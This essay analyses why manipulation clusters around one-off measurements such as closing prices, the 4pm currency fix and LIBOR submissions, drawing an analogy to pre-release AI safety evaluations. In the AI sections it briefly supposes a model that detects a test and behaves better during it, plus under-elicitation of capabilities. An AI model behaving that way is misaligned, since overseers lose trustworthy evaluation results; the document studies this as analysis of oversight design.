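# Why incentives to distort oversight concentrate around irreversible snapshot decisions

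## Closing prices, benchmark fixes and AI release tests: the background

A snapshot is a measurement taken at one moment, or over a short period, that is used to represent a longer one. The last share prices in March are used to value a fund's holdings for the quarter, the 4 p.m. exchange rate is used as the day's rate, and a few weeks of tests on a new AI model are used to judge how it will behave over months of use. People whose money or product launch depends on a snapshot have a reason to distort it, and that reason is strongest when the measurement is taken. Economists and regulators have documented this in financial markets for decades. AI companies and governments now test models shortly before release, which raises the question of how much of the financial experience applies to those tests.

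In early 2008 Eric Wanger, a fund manager in Chicago, was running a fund worth about $14.5 million at its peak that April. Roughly a tenth of it was in AltiGen, a maker of phone systems whose shares traded thinly. Late on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, AltiGen was selling for $1.42. Wanger then placed an order that became the last trade of the day, at $1.65. This 16% rise lifted the reported value of the whole fund by nearly 2%. By the end of April the shares were back at $1.44, and he did it again. These details come from the *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2012), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. Wanger settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

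Marking the close is the practice of trading near the end of the session to move the closing price. The SEC counted fifteen instances between 2008 and 2010, all but one at the end of a month or quarter. Wanger normally bought through a broker, whom he had told "not to trash the market" and who promised to be "stealthy", as expected of a buyer who wants a low price. For the closing trades, he bypassed the broker and placed the orders himself.

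The trades earned Wanger only $2,269.81 in extra management fees over the whole period, but he also wanted to grow the fund to $100 million and had raised only about $3.5 million in six months. He was sending the inflated results to current and prospective investors, which misled both groups, and the current investors were also paying for the overpriced shares. In the spring of 2008 he told people who asked that the fund had finished the quarter "down only a bit more than 3%". His lawyers had argued that the trades were immaterial because the fees were so small. The SEC's *Order Denying Application for Consent to Associate* (2017) found no error in a judge's refusal to dismiss the case on that ground, since he had allegedly made the trades deliberately and repeatedly to inflate performance.

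### What hangs on a closing price

A closing price is the official price of a share at the end of the trading day. Some exchanges use the price of the last trade, and others set the price in a short auction. It matters because many other people base calculations on it. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, list these uses and the people who have tried to exploit them.

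Mutual funds value their holdings at closing prices, which determine what investors pay to enter the fund and receive when they leave. These values also affect the fund's ranking against competitors and, commonly, the manager's pay. Hedge funds typically charge 2% of assets and 20% of profits a year, so a jump on the last day of a measurement period raises both parts of the fee. According to regulators and industry experts in *Fund Managers Lift Results With Timely Trading Sprees*, a fund with a large holding in a small stock can raise the value of the whole holding by buying as few as 100 more shares. *Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) found that equity mutual fund managers made last-minute purchases at the ends of quarters of stocks they already held.

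Closing prices also have uses that have little to do with funds. The payout on a derivative, a contract whose value is based on the price of something else, may depend on a share's closing price, and so may the terms of a takeover or a new share issue. An investor who has borrowed against shares faces a margin call, a demand for more collateral, if the shares close too low. An exchange may remove a company whose share price falls below a minimum, and closing prices on certain days help determine which companies enter a stock index.

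Some of these consequences are gradual, as when a fund's value moves by a cent because the price did, while others, such as a margin call, either happen or do not. A trigger is the rule that turns a reading into a consequence, and a gate is a trigger with only two outcomes, proceed or do not proceed. A very small push to the reading can change a gate's outcome when the reading is near the threshold, but even a large push may not when it is far away.

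### The 4pm currency fix

Banks and their customers trade currencies directly with one another, so no exchange publishes a currency's price as it would a share's. Riksbank (2015), the Swedish central bank, gave this as the reason that reference rates exist. A benchmark fix is a reference rate that an administrator computes at a set time, from trades or reports, and that people then write into many contracts.

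The most important benchmark fix for currencies is the WMR rate at 4pm London time, known as "the 4pm fix". It dates from 1994, when investors wanted to compare portfolios without differences caused only by the exchange rates each had used (FTSE Russell, *WMR FX Benchmarks, Spot, Forward, NDF and Metal Rates*, 2024). Its users today are index providers, asset managers valuing funds, companies drawing up accounts, and parties settling derivatives (Gaudiosi, *WMR Intraday Spot Rate benchmarks*, 2026). The hour suits them because the major European share markets close around then. Funds holding some $6 trillion follow indices that use the rate, according to *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018).

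Between 3:57:30 and 4:02:30, the administrator samples one trade a second from each trading platform it uses. It takes the median price of trades at the dealers' buying price and the median of those at their selling price, and sets the fix at the midpoint. The window lasted one minute until February 2015. LSEG, the exchange group behind the benchmark, was still sampling every second and using medians when it consulted on how to round the rates (LSEG, 2026).

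Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, use a forward contract on gold to explain why markets want a single benchmark price despite the temptation it creates. Two parties agree on a price now and promise to settle, on a later date, the difference between that price and the market price of the day. One of them then gains from a high estimate of the market price and the other from a low one. Without an independent figure, they may quarrel over the payment, resort to delivering actual gold, which costs more, or never sign the contract at all. A published benchmark prevents that quarrel. It also attracts trade that would otherwise happen elsewhere. For example, someone who would do best to exchange currency at 5pm trades at 4pm instead, when the benchmark is set, because other traders are active then and a client can check the price.

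So a lot of money depends on one figure. Duffie and Stein point out that a trader with a large enough position profits from a distortion of a single basis point (0.01%). On a $10 billion position, that distortion is worth $1 million.

Currency dealers also have a more ordinary reason to be active around the fix, which the co-chair of an international review of these benchmarks by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described in a speech, *The FSB Work on Benchmark Reform* (2014). About fifteen minutes before the fix, a client calls the bank and asks to deal at the fix price, whatever it turns out to be, with no fee. If the client is buying euros, the bank will have to supply them at that price, so it buys some in advance. If its own buying pushes the fix up, the bank gains and the client pays more. The same purchases can be a sensible hedge or a way of cheating the client, and the speaker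 thought it very hard to tell which by watching the price. The review's *Final Report on Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014) traced the worries about the benchmark to incentives created by the structure of trading around it.

### AI release tests

A deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behavior or safeguards, and its result affects whether a company releases the model or uses it internally. Testers might check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, or whether a determined attacker can get past its filters.

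The developer runs many of these tests itself, since it has the model first and knows it best. Outside evaluators run others, usually at the developer's invitation. Governments also take part, though mostly on a voluntary basis in Britain and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its access can also depend on another government. In October 2026 the US administration withdrew its request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the institute until release, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

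The American scheme is based on Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes and criticises. Security agencies measure a model's hacking abilities against a classified standard. If the model meets it, they ask a participating developer to hand the model over for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

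The company's response to a test result then depends largely on its own safety framework, a published policy that ties results to precautions. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the company had to upgrade its safeguards when a model reached a certain capability threshold. The policy has since become less automatic. A February 2026 rewrite added reports that estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models.

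Anthropic applied such a threshold the same month, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the one for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. But Anthropic wrote that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

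### The common structure, and three ways to distort it

All of these arrangements have a measured party, a reading, a trigger and a consequence.

| | Closing price | 4pm fix | Deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured party | Fund and its manager | Bank or trader with business at the fix | Developer, and the model itself |
| Reading | Price at the end of the quarter | Midpoint of two medians over five minutes | Test results before release |
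| Trigger | Formula for fund value and fees | Settlement clause in a contract | Threshold in a safety framework |
| Consequence | Reported return, fees, new investors | A payment | Release, delay or stronger safeguards |

"Measured party" fits the currency market only loosely, because the fix measures the whole market rather than any one bank. The term here means a party with a stake in the reading and some influence over it. In the AI column, two parties fit that description, and one of them is the system being tested.

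Distortion here means any act that makes the reading differ from what ordinary conditions would have produced. It need not be illegal or intended to deceive. Leaving out intent makes the definition easier to apply, since a currency dealer's motives are hard to infer from the price. Distortion can take three forms.

The most direct way to distort a measurement is to alter the reading without changing what it measures. LIBOR, an interest rate to which trillions of dollars of loans were tied, came from a daily poll in which large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some banks gave figures that were too low in order to look sound. Traders had also for years been asking the colleagues who submitted the figures for numbers that suited their positions. Duffie and Stein reproduce some of these messages, including "We need low 1M and 3M libor"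 from March 2006. The false answers changed the published rate but not what the banks actually paid to borrow. Similarly, a developer who misreported an AI system's test score would change the published result but not the system.

Wanger, by contrast, briefly changed the thing being measured. AltiGen really did trade at $1.65, so an auditor who compared the closing price with the record of trades would have found that they matched. The AI equivalent is a model that detects a test and behaves better during it, or a developer who turns on a safeguard for testers but never for customers.

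Choosing what or when to measure can also produce a misleading result, even if the people measuring report honestly and disturb nothing. With AI models, the obvious case is under-elicitation, which means testing a model with too little effort to bring out what it can do. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and nothing suggests that anyone left the techniques out on purpose. In the same review, Anthropic said that one round of tests had finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which suggests that a fixed date can distort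 a result even when nobody is trying to.

### The claim

Four premises explain why distortion should concentrate at the moment of measurement rather than spread over the whole quarter or the whole life of a model.

1. The reading alone decides. Whoever applies the trigger looks at the number and at nothing else that might contradict it.
2. The measured party knows the moment in advance. Wanger needed only a calendar.
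3. The measured party can move the reading cheaply for a short time, even if holding it there for longer would be ruinous or impossible. A thinly traded share is ideal for this, and the dollar–euro rate much less so.
4. Nobody revisits the consequence once the moment has passed, so it does not matter that the price, or the model's behaviour, soon returns to normal.

If all four conditions hold, a party that wants a better outcome gets the most from its effort by concentrating it on one known moment. If any condition fails, the incentive to focus on that moment should weaken.

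The fourth premise is weaker than irreversibility, though the two are easy to confuse. A consequence is irreversible if no one can undo it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies that strangers have downloaded. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but doing so is disruptive because customers have come to rely on it. The extra fees in the Wanger case were neither irreversible nor disruptive to reverse. A bank transfer could have reversed them, yet they stood for four years before the SEC ordered his firm in 2012 to pay over the $2,269.81 with $121.94 in interest.

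## When a single measurement is worth distorting

Whether someone bothers to distort a measurement depends on how much they would gain from changing it and how much the change would cost them. Suppose a trader holds a contract on 100 million shares that pays out according to Friday's closing price. Each extra penny on the close then earns the trader £1 million, which we call Q. To lift the price, the trader has to buy shares for more than they are worth, and loses the difference when the price falls back. Lifting the price twice as far takes roughly twice as many shares at twice the average overpayment, so it costs about four times as much. This cost can be modelled as ½cx², where x is the price increase in pence and c is lower for thinly traded shares, whose prices are easier to move.

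The trader's profit is then Qx − ½cx². A very small push costs almost nothing, so anyone with a stake in the close gains by pushing at least a little. Once the price has moved by x, pushing it further earns Q per penny and costs cx per penny, so profit peaks at x = Q/c, where it equals Q²/2c. With Q = £1 million per penny and c = £2 million per penny squared, the best push is half a penny. The contract pays £0.5 million more and the share purchases lose £0.25 million, leaving a profit of £0.25 million.

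Pushing the price up on Thursday would cost just as much and earn nothing, because the contract pays only on Friday's close. If the price fell back every night, keeping it up all week would take five pushes, which would cost £1.25 million and still earn only £0.5 million. So the trader pushes only at Friday's close. If the contract paid on the average of several closes, each push would earn less, because it would move only one of the closes being averaged.

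Profit grows with the square of the position, Q. A trader with twice the position pushes the price twice as far and makes £1 million, four times as much. Halving the position removes three-quarters of the profit, which is one argument for limiting the positions that traders can carry into settlement. *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts* (Dutt and Harris, 2005) develops a model for such limits that regulators can use where surveillance is weak.

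Each extra cent on AltiGen's closing price raised the reported value of Eric Wanger's fund by about $10,000, but most of his Q came from the new investors that a higher value might attract.

Q and c often come from different markets, and the market that sets the price can be far smaller. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. The trades behind the price index there cover about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the futures contracts that settle on it cover more than 75 million units for many delivery months. A trader holding a tenth of those contracts would gain $75,000 for each cent the index rose, and could raise it by buying gas in the smaller market.

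Traders whose transactions are used to compute a benchmark therefore have a conflict of interest. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) models this conflict. Each trader knows privately how much they would earn by distorting the benchmark, and weighs that against the loss from trading at a distorted price. The administrator sees only the trades, cannot punish or reward anyone, and has to decide how much weight to give each trade. Small trades are a particular worry because they are cheap to distort. Duffie and Dworczak's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explains an early version of the model without its mathematics and mentions a trick attributed to oil traders: selling a small amount at a loss to lower the published price, then buying shiploads at the lower price.

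The formula unrealistically makes a tiny push almost free. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) adds a fixed cost, which the manipulator pays for each price they push, however small the push. On a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single party controls, this is the fee for having a trade recorded. With one reading, a push is worthwhile only if Q²/2c exceeds the fixed cost. In the example above, a fixed cost of £0.3 million would stop the trader, while one of £0.2 million would leave the size of the push unchanged. An expected fine has the same effect if its size does not depend on how far the price moved.

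Some measurements cost so little to distort, relative to what depends on them, that a moderate fee would not deter manipulation. Hernando-Veciana cites the crypto lending platform Mango Markets, where a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token, borrowed more than $116 million against it, and defaulted.

### A prize for crossing a line

Many rewards jump when a measurement crosses a threshold. On some blockchain lending platforms, for example, anyone can force the sale of a borrower's collateral once its published value falls below a set level. A manipulator who stands to profit from the sale looks for the cheapest way to push the value to that level, and gains nothing by pushing it less or more than that.

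Suppose c is still £2 million per penny squared, but the proportional gain is replaced with a fixed prize V of £1 million, which the trader receives only if the share closes at or above a certain price. If the share would otherwise have closed d pence short, raising it to that price costs ½cd². The trader does this if the cost is less than V, which means d is less than √(2V/c), or one penny.

| Shortfall without a push | Cost of reaching the line | Trader's profit |
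|---|---|---|
| 0.1p | £0.01m | £0.99m |
| 0.5p | £0.25m | £0.75m |
| 0.9p | £0.81m | £0.19m |
| 1.1p | £1.21m | None, so no push |
| Already over the line | Nothing | £1m without a push |

All the distortion now comes from traders less than a penny short of the line, and those closest to it gain the most. Closing prices would pile up exactly at the line, with a gap just below. In practice, nobody knows precisely where a share would otherwise have closed, so a trader slightly over the line might push the price a little for safety, and one slightly under might overshoot. Prices would therefore cluster less sharply at the line.

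A proportional reward leads every trader with the same Q and c to push the price by the same half penny, wherever it starts. An observer who knew Q and c could subtract that half penny. With a threshold, most readings are undistorted, but some of those near the threshold are on the wrong side of it, and only the side matters. An observer who sees a share close exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether it would have closed there anyway or was pushed up from 0.9p below.

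### Sales targets and running totals

Sales jobs offer a way to check this reasoning, because some employers pay a commission on every sale and others pay a bonus for reaching a target. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target and can see how the month is going. A salesperson who is still far from the target near the end of the month, or who has already passed it, may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. Only someone just short of the target has a reason to hurry sales through.

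*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which an employer does best to avoid such targets. In the simplest version of the model, the worker sees the record so far in each period, decides how hard to try, and makes one sale or none. The employer pays at the end and can base the payment on the full record in any way. Given certain assumptions, mainly about the worker's attitude to risk, the best scheme is a base salary plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever it happens. Moving a sale from April to March then leaves the worker's total pay unchanged, and the incentive to make one more sale is the same on the last day of the month as on the first.

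In an earlier model by the economist James Mirrlees, by contrast, a worker chooses a level of effort once, before seeing any results. The employer can then do almost perfectly by setting a lenient target and a severe penalty for missing it, because a very bad result is strong evidence of slacking. Holmstrom explains that this scheme performs poorly once workers learn something before choosing their effort. So a target is much easier to defend when the people subject to it can't tell how close they are to meeting it.

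Proportional pay removes the incentive to shift sales only because it depends on total sales. A fund manager's fee can also be proportional, but to the fund's value on particular days. Inflating the value on one of those days raises the fee, and the manager keeps the increase even if the value later falls. The fund's reported return is closer to a running total, since an inflated price at the end of March makes April's return look worse. That may be one reason Wanger had to inflate prices again. Even pay based on total sales doesn't discourage a salesperson from inventing sales, because those raise the total.

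In 1998, the economist Paul Oyer studied what happens when rewards do jump. Executives and salespeople often have annual targets, so he looked for the effects of those targets in the reported revenue of firms across many industries. According to Steenburgh, who later studied sales bonuses, Oyer found that revenue tended to rise in the fourth quarter of a firm's fiscal year and dip in the first. Ordinary seasonal variation doesn't seem to explain this, because fiscal years end in different months at different firms and the pattern appeared on top of the usual calendar cycle.

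Company totals cannot show whether salespeople were shifting orders between quarters or working harder as the deadline approached. Working harder would benefit the employer and would not be distortion in any troubling sense. Steenburgh examined individual salespeople and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly led them to work harder.

Evidence from a software company points the other way. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) describes a study by Ian Larkin of nearly 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000, made by 412 salespeople over seven years. Their commission plan paid more for four deals in one quarter than for one deal in each of four quarters. Salespeople timed their deals to suit the plan, which lost the company revenue. The average discount was over 30%. A salesperson can move a deal by offering the customer a discount to sign by Friday, and the employer bears the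 cost, so the model's c is low for the person who decides. This may account for some of the difference between the two studies, though the pay plans also differed.

People far from the line behave much as the model predicts. A Swedish electronics chain with 100 shops set monthly quotas, and its executives noticed that after a slow first week, staff decided the quota was out of reach and made little effort for the rest of the month. McCombs School of Business' *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that the chain responded by switching to daily quotas halfway through the year.

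### If everyone expects the push

Traders know about these incentives, so why do they not allow for them? If everyone expects the closing price to be half a penny too high, a half-penny push should fool no one.

A manipulator doesn't have to fool anyone when a contract settles at an official price, because the settlement clause uses that price whatever the parties think of it. The other side can protect itself only by asking for better terms when the contract is made, and to do that it has to know which way the manipulator will push the price.

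Kumar and Seppi (1990), in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, show how a trader can keep this hidden. They study cash-settled futures, which pay out a price difference like the forward contract on gold. The trader in their model has no special knowledge of what the goods are worth. The trader takes a futures position in the first period, then buys or sells the goods in the second to move the price that settles it.

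Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, explains why the futures contract is essential to the manipulator. A trader who pushes a price up by buying will normally push it down again by selling, so buying and reselling earns nothing. A futures position doesn't have to be resold, because it expires at the settlement price. It is also cheap to acquire. When the futures trade, nobody yet has private information about the value, so dealers see little danger in a large order and barely adjust their prices. By settlement, some traders know more than the dealers. A dealer who sees heavy buying then raises the price in case the buyer is one of them, which increases the payoff on the manipulator's futures.

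The manipulator also chooses at random whether to bet on a rise or a fall, so even if other traders are certain that a push is coming, they don't know whether to add half a penny to their estimate or subtract it.

Kumar and Seppi find that competition drives manipulators' profits to zero as their number grows, but that their trading still affects how easily everyone else can buy and sell.

Pirrong gives two examples from energy markets. In early 2006, the hedge fund Amaranth held large contracts that gained value if natural gas futures settled at a low price, and it sold large volumes of those futures in the half hour that determined the price. In the second example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, accused the trading firm Optiver of manipulating oil and fuel prices in 2008. According to the regulator, Optiver agreed to trade at whatever the settlement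 price turned out to be, then traded heavily in the opposite direction shortly before and during the two-minute settlement window. If it had agreed to buy, for instance, its selling lowered the price it would pay.

On many of the days in question, prices did not return to their earlier level soon after Optiver stopped. The model predicts this when dealers mistake a push for information, so the absence of a reversal does not prove that nobody pushed the price.

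People who interpret a measurement have more chance to correct for distortion than people who feed it into a formula. *The manipulation of closing prices* (Hillion and Suominen, 2004) examines such a case. A share closed at $100 yesterday, and today a broker sells a large block for a customer at $90 a share. The customer cannot see prices during the day, so he judges the broker by the closing price. A close of $90 suggests that the market fell and the broker did a decent job, while a close of $100 suggests that the broker sold badly. The broker therefore sells some shares at the end of the day to bring the close down, hoping to earn a higher commission next time.

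The customer in their model understands all this, allows for it correctly, and ends up with an accurate view of the broker's skill. Yet the broker still pushes. The simple model shows why. Let the customer expect a push of size e and subtract it from the reading. The broker's profit is now

Q(x − e) − ½cx².

The broker cannot change e, so the best push is still Q/c. With the earlier numbers, the customer subtracts half a penny. A broker who pushes by half a penny gains nothing in reputation and loses £0.25 million. A broker who doesn't push saves that money but looks like a bad broker, because the customer subtracts the half penny anyway, which costs the broker £0.5 million. Brokers would be better off if they could promise not to push and have customers believe them.

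Trading in Paris showed some of the patterns this would produce. Hillion and Suominen studied the 40 shares in the main index in early 1995, when the price of the day's last trade was still the official close. More than 2.5% of all transactions during continuous trading took place in the last minute, ten times the average for a minute. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, so anyone who only wanted to reduce their holdings overnight would have done better to trade a few minutes earlier. Traders were also more likely to hide the size of their orders. These patterns don't show that any broker pushed a price on purpose, but they don't fit well with the familiar explanation that people trade late to avoid overnight risk.

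Customers can correct perfectly only if they know how hard the broker will push. Suppose instead that half of all brokers push by half a penny, the other half never push, and customers cannot tell them apart. The sensible correction is then a quarter of a penny. With the same Q and c, a broker who pushes gains £0.25 million in reputation and spends £0.25 million doing so, and therefore breaks even. A broker who never pushes loses £0.25 million. Customers misjudge both kinds of broker, even though they are right on average.

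Who bears the cost depends on who can adjust. In the broker model, the customer loses nothing and the broker bears the whole cost, which Hillion and Suominen think might explain why institutions trading in Paris, and not the exchange, asked for the closing procedure to be changed. In a futures market, whoever holds the other side of the contracts bears the losses, which can be much larger than the manipulator's gain. The regulator put Optiver's profit at roughly $1 million to $2 million. But its trades also moved the prices of later contracts and related fuels. Pirrong estimates that this changed the value of other traders' positions by orders of magnitude more, though some of those traders gained what others lost.

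When many traders manipulate a settlement price at once, even they may end up worse off. In Zhang's model, people buy futures to insure against changes in a good's price, and the traders who can move that price hold futures too. Each of these traders gains on average from moving the settlement price in their favour, but the others also move it in ways they can't predict. This makes the contract less reliable insurance for everyone who holds it, and the added risk can outweigh the manipulators' gains. In some settings, limiting the manipulators' positions would benefit the whole market, including the manipulators.

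## What closing prices and currency fixes show

If the reasoning above is right, share prices should rise late in the day on dates that matter to someone's pay or reputation, and then fall back. Mutual funds are a good place to look, because they publish their value every day and their quarterly and annual returns attract the most attention.

Carhart and colleagues compared the daily returns of 2,829 American equity funds between 1985 and 1997 with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. On an ordinary day, about half of the funds beat the index. On the last trading day of the year 80% did, but only 37% did on the next trading day. For the other three quarters, the figures were 62% on the last trading day and 40% on the next.

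They also used published indices for different types of fund. The table covers funds that invest in fast-growing companies, small or large, from 1992 to 2000. It shows, in percentage points, how much better or worse than usual these funds did relative to funds that track the S&P 500.

| | Small companies, last day | Small companies, next day | Large companies, last day | Large companies, next day |
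|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end | +1.74 | −0.96 | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Other quarter-ends | +0.87 | −0.83 | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Other month-ends | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The swings are largest for small companies, whose share prices take the least money to move. Over a year, the funds that held them gained an extra 4.35 points on the last days of the four quarters and lost 3.45 points on the days after.

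Tax selling can't explain what happens at the ends of March, June and September. Some investors sell losing shares to reduce their tax bills, but they do so in December, which affects prices around the new year. Monthly flows of money, such as transfers into retirement accounts, would show up at every month-end, but fund returns moved much less at month-ends in the middle of a quarter.

Records of individual trades from 1993 to 1999 narrow down the timing. In the last half-hour of the year, shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose 1.12 percentage points more than usual for that time of day. At other quarter-ends, the extra rise was 0.26 points. The number of trades in that half-hour was 17% above normal at year-end and 14% at other quarter-ends, and the excess was greatest in the final five minutes.

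The smallest shares also rose by an extra 0.22 points late on ordinary month-ends, almost as much as at quarter-ends. Some of this may come from managers who report monthly doing the same thing. Wanger pushed up AltiGen's price at the end of April as well as March. But buyers hurrying to trade before the close would have a similar effect, and the trading records don't include buyers' names.

### Which funds rose most

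The obvious suspects are funds slightly behind the S&P 500 near the end of the year. If beating the index brings the manager a bonus or new investors, annual returns should cluster just above it, as closing prices did in the earlier example of a fixed prize.

Carhart and colleagues looked for this in 15,541 annual returns from 1985 to 1998. They found 86 that fell short of the index by 0.1 percentage points, 81 that matched it, and 74 that beat it by 0.1 points. They found no significant pile-up just above zero either, where returns would land if managers raised them slightly to avoid reporting a loss.

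Mutual funds may have had nothing to gain from beating the S&P 500 itself, since research has found that doing so does not bring a fund significantly more new money. Investors favour the very top performers, so an extra point of return is worth more to a fund already near the top than to one in the middle. In the simple model, the leaders have the largest Q and should push hardest. On the last day of the year, the top 5% of funds beat the index by an average of 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The next day they fell behind it by 0.64 points, compared with 0.35 for the rest.

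This doesn't prove that the leading funds pushed up the prices themselves. Funds often own the same shares, so one manager's purchases can raise the value of other funds too, and Carhart and colleagues had no record of who placed the orders. They did find that shares in the leading funds' published portfolios were more inflated at the end of the year than other shares of similar size and recent performance.

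### What the prosecuted cases looked like

Regulators can find out who placed an order. In 1998 and 1999, fund managers at RT Capital, a Canadian firm with $34 billion under management, deliberately pushed up closing prices 53 times, as Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recount in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*. This added more than $38 million to the reported value of the firm's portfolios, and the firm charged clients a fixed percentage of that value.

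On the last trading day of February 1999, RT Capital's managers overpaid by about $1,200 for shares in Multibank NT Financial, and the reported value of their holding rose by $3.2 million. The firm earned only a percentage of that increase in fees, so the extra fee on this one holding may not have been much more than $1,200. But the managers' pay also depended on their reported results. If they bought the shares with clients' money, as Wanger did, the clients paid the extra $1,200.

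In *Measuring closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007) measured how such pushes affect a market, using 160 instances from six legal cases in the United States and Canada, where each instance is one share on one day. They compared the end of each manipulated day with the same share's trading over 42 earlier days, then subtracted the corresponding change in all other shares on the exchange. This removes anything that affected the whole market that day, such as the usual rush at the end of a month.

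By this measure, the manipulation raised the share's late-day return by 1.41 percentage points, and the price fell by about as much by the next morning. Trades were more than three times as frequent, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. A comparison with similar shares on the same day put the effect on returns at 2.25 percentage points. The first estimate may be too low because someone had already been manipulating some of the shares unnoticed during the 42 earlier days.

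Prices moved about twice as far in shares that traded fewer than ten times a day as in busier ones. Manipulators also traded differently depending on how many closing prices they wanted to influence. On isolated month-ends, when they could put all their resources into one closing price, manipulation made late trades 15.5% larger than they would otherwise have been. People who pushed a price for several days in a row made smaller trades than usual.

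These are the cases that regulators caught, and surveillance software looks for such jumps in price and volume. The resulting bias is probably smaller than it sounds, because each legal case contained about 27 instances, and investigators would have found many of them, including weaker attempts, by reading a trader's records after a few had set off alerts. But every manipulator in the sample attracted attention at least once, and all of them were trying to raise a price, although a trader who had bet on a fall would have had just as much reason to push one down.

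### Estimating what regulators miss

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) tried to estimate how much manipulation is never prosecuted. They compared 184 prosecuted instances with about 1.25 million other closing prices from the same exchanges. The prosecuted instances came from eight legal cases and involved 31 stocks on two American and two Canadian exchanges between 1998 and 2005.

They explain their method with an imaginary population of 100 people. Half have a high IQ and half a low one, and each half contains ten manipulators. All 20 manipulators are comfortable with risk, and nobody else is. The authorities catch nine of the ten manipulators with low IQs but only one of the ten with high IQs. Anyone who relied on convictions would conclude that only 10% of the population are manipulators, half the true figure, and that people with low IQs are nine times as likely as people with high IQs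 to be manipulators.

Suppose a researcher can see everyone's IQ and attitude to risk, and knows that IQ affects only whether manipulators get caught and attitude to risk affects only whether people manipulate. The researcher starts with the low-IQ group because it has more convictions. Nine of the ten people in that group who are comfortable with risk have convictions, which suggests that 90% of such people are manipulators. The high-IQ group also contains ten people who are comfortable with risk, so it should contain about nine manipulators. That makes 18 in all, close to the true 20. The full method estimates offending and detection together, so each estimate improves the other, which in principle removes the remaining error.

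In the stock market, the date and the proportion of a company's stock that mutual funds own correspond to attitude to risk, because they help predict manipulation. Facts that emerge only afterwards, such as how far the price jumped and whether it fell back the next morning, correspond to IQ, because they affect whether surveillance software raises an alert. The two groups aren't perfectly separate, since a careful manipulator considers alerts when deciding how far to push the price. But Comerton-Forde and Putniņš got similar results when they also allowed the price jump to predict manipulation.

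They estimate that between 1.08% and 1.14% of closing prices were manipulated. An average share trades on about 250 days a year, so that is nearly three manipulated closes per share each year. They also estimate that for every instance regulators prosecuted, another 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted. The method can't separate the undetected cases from those that were detected but not prosecuted. Regulators drop many cases they detect because proving intent often takes a recorded phone call or an email, and sometimes they only warn the trader.

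Month-ends, including quarter-ends, accounted for 31% of the prosecuted instances but only 5% of the other closing prices. Quarter-ends alone accounted for 20% and 2%. Regulators may watch quarter-ends more closely, which would exaggerate the pattern, but the pattern remains in the estimates that allow for missed cases. For a share that no mutual fund owns, the coefficients imply that the odds of manipulation are between four and eight times as high at a quarter-end as on a mid-month day. This ratio rises with mutual fund ownership.

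More than two-thirds of the prosecuted instances still fell on other days. Some of these had their own deadlines. In 1999, the price of a corporate acquisition depended on Southern Union's average closing price over ten days. The broker Baron Capital, whose clients had a large stake in Southern Union, made the last trade on seven of those days and accounted for 78% of the trading over the period. In another case, a Toronto trader whose firm based pay on the market value of the shares the trader held pushed up closing prices over about four months. The sample contains only manipulation of closing prices, so it can show that manipulators favour certain dates but not that they prefer the close to other times of day.

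Manipulators tended to choose moderately traded shares. The prices of heavily traded shares are expensive to move, while the least traded shares make up little of any large fund and rarely have derivatives based on them.

The study found no visible effect of derivatives themselves on manipulation. None of the 184 instances fell on a day when options expired, even though options pay out according to a share's price on that day, which gives traders a reason to manipulate it. This is weak evidence, because only about 1% of the other closing prices in the study came from expiry days, so chance alone would have produced about two instances. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also caution that their measures of how easily a share trades may hide an effect of options, because options tend to exist on heavily traded shares.

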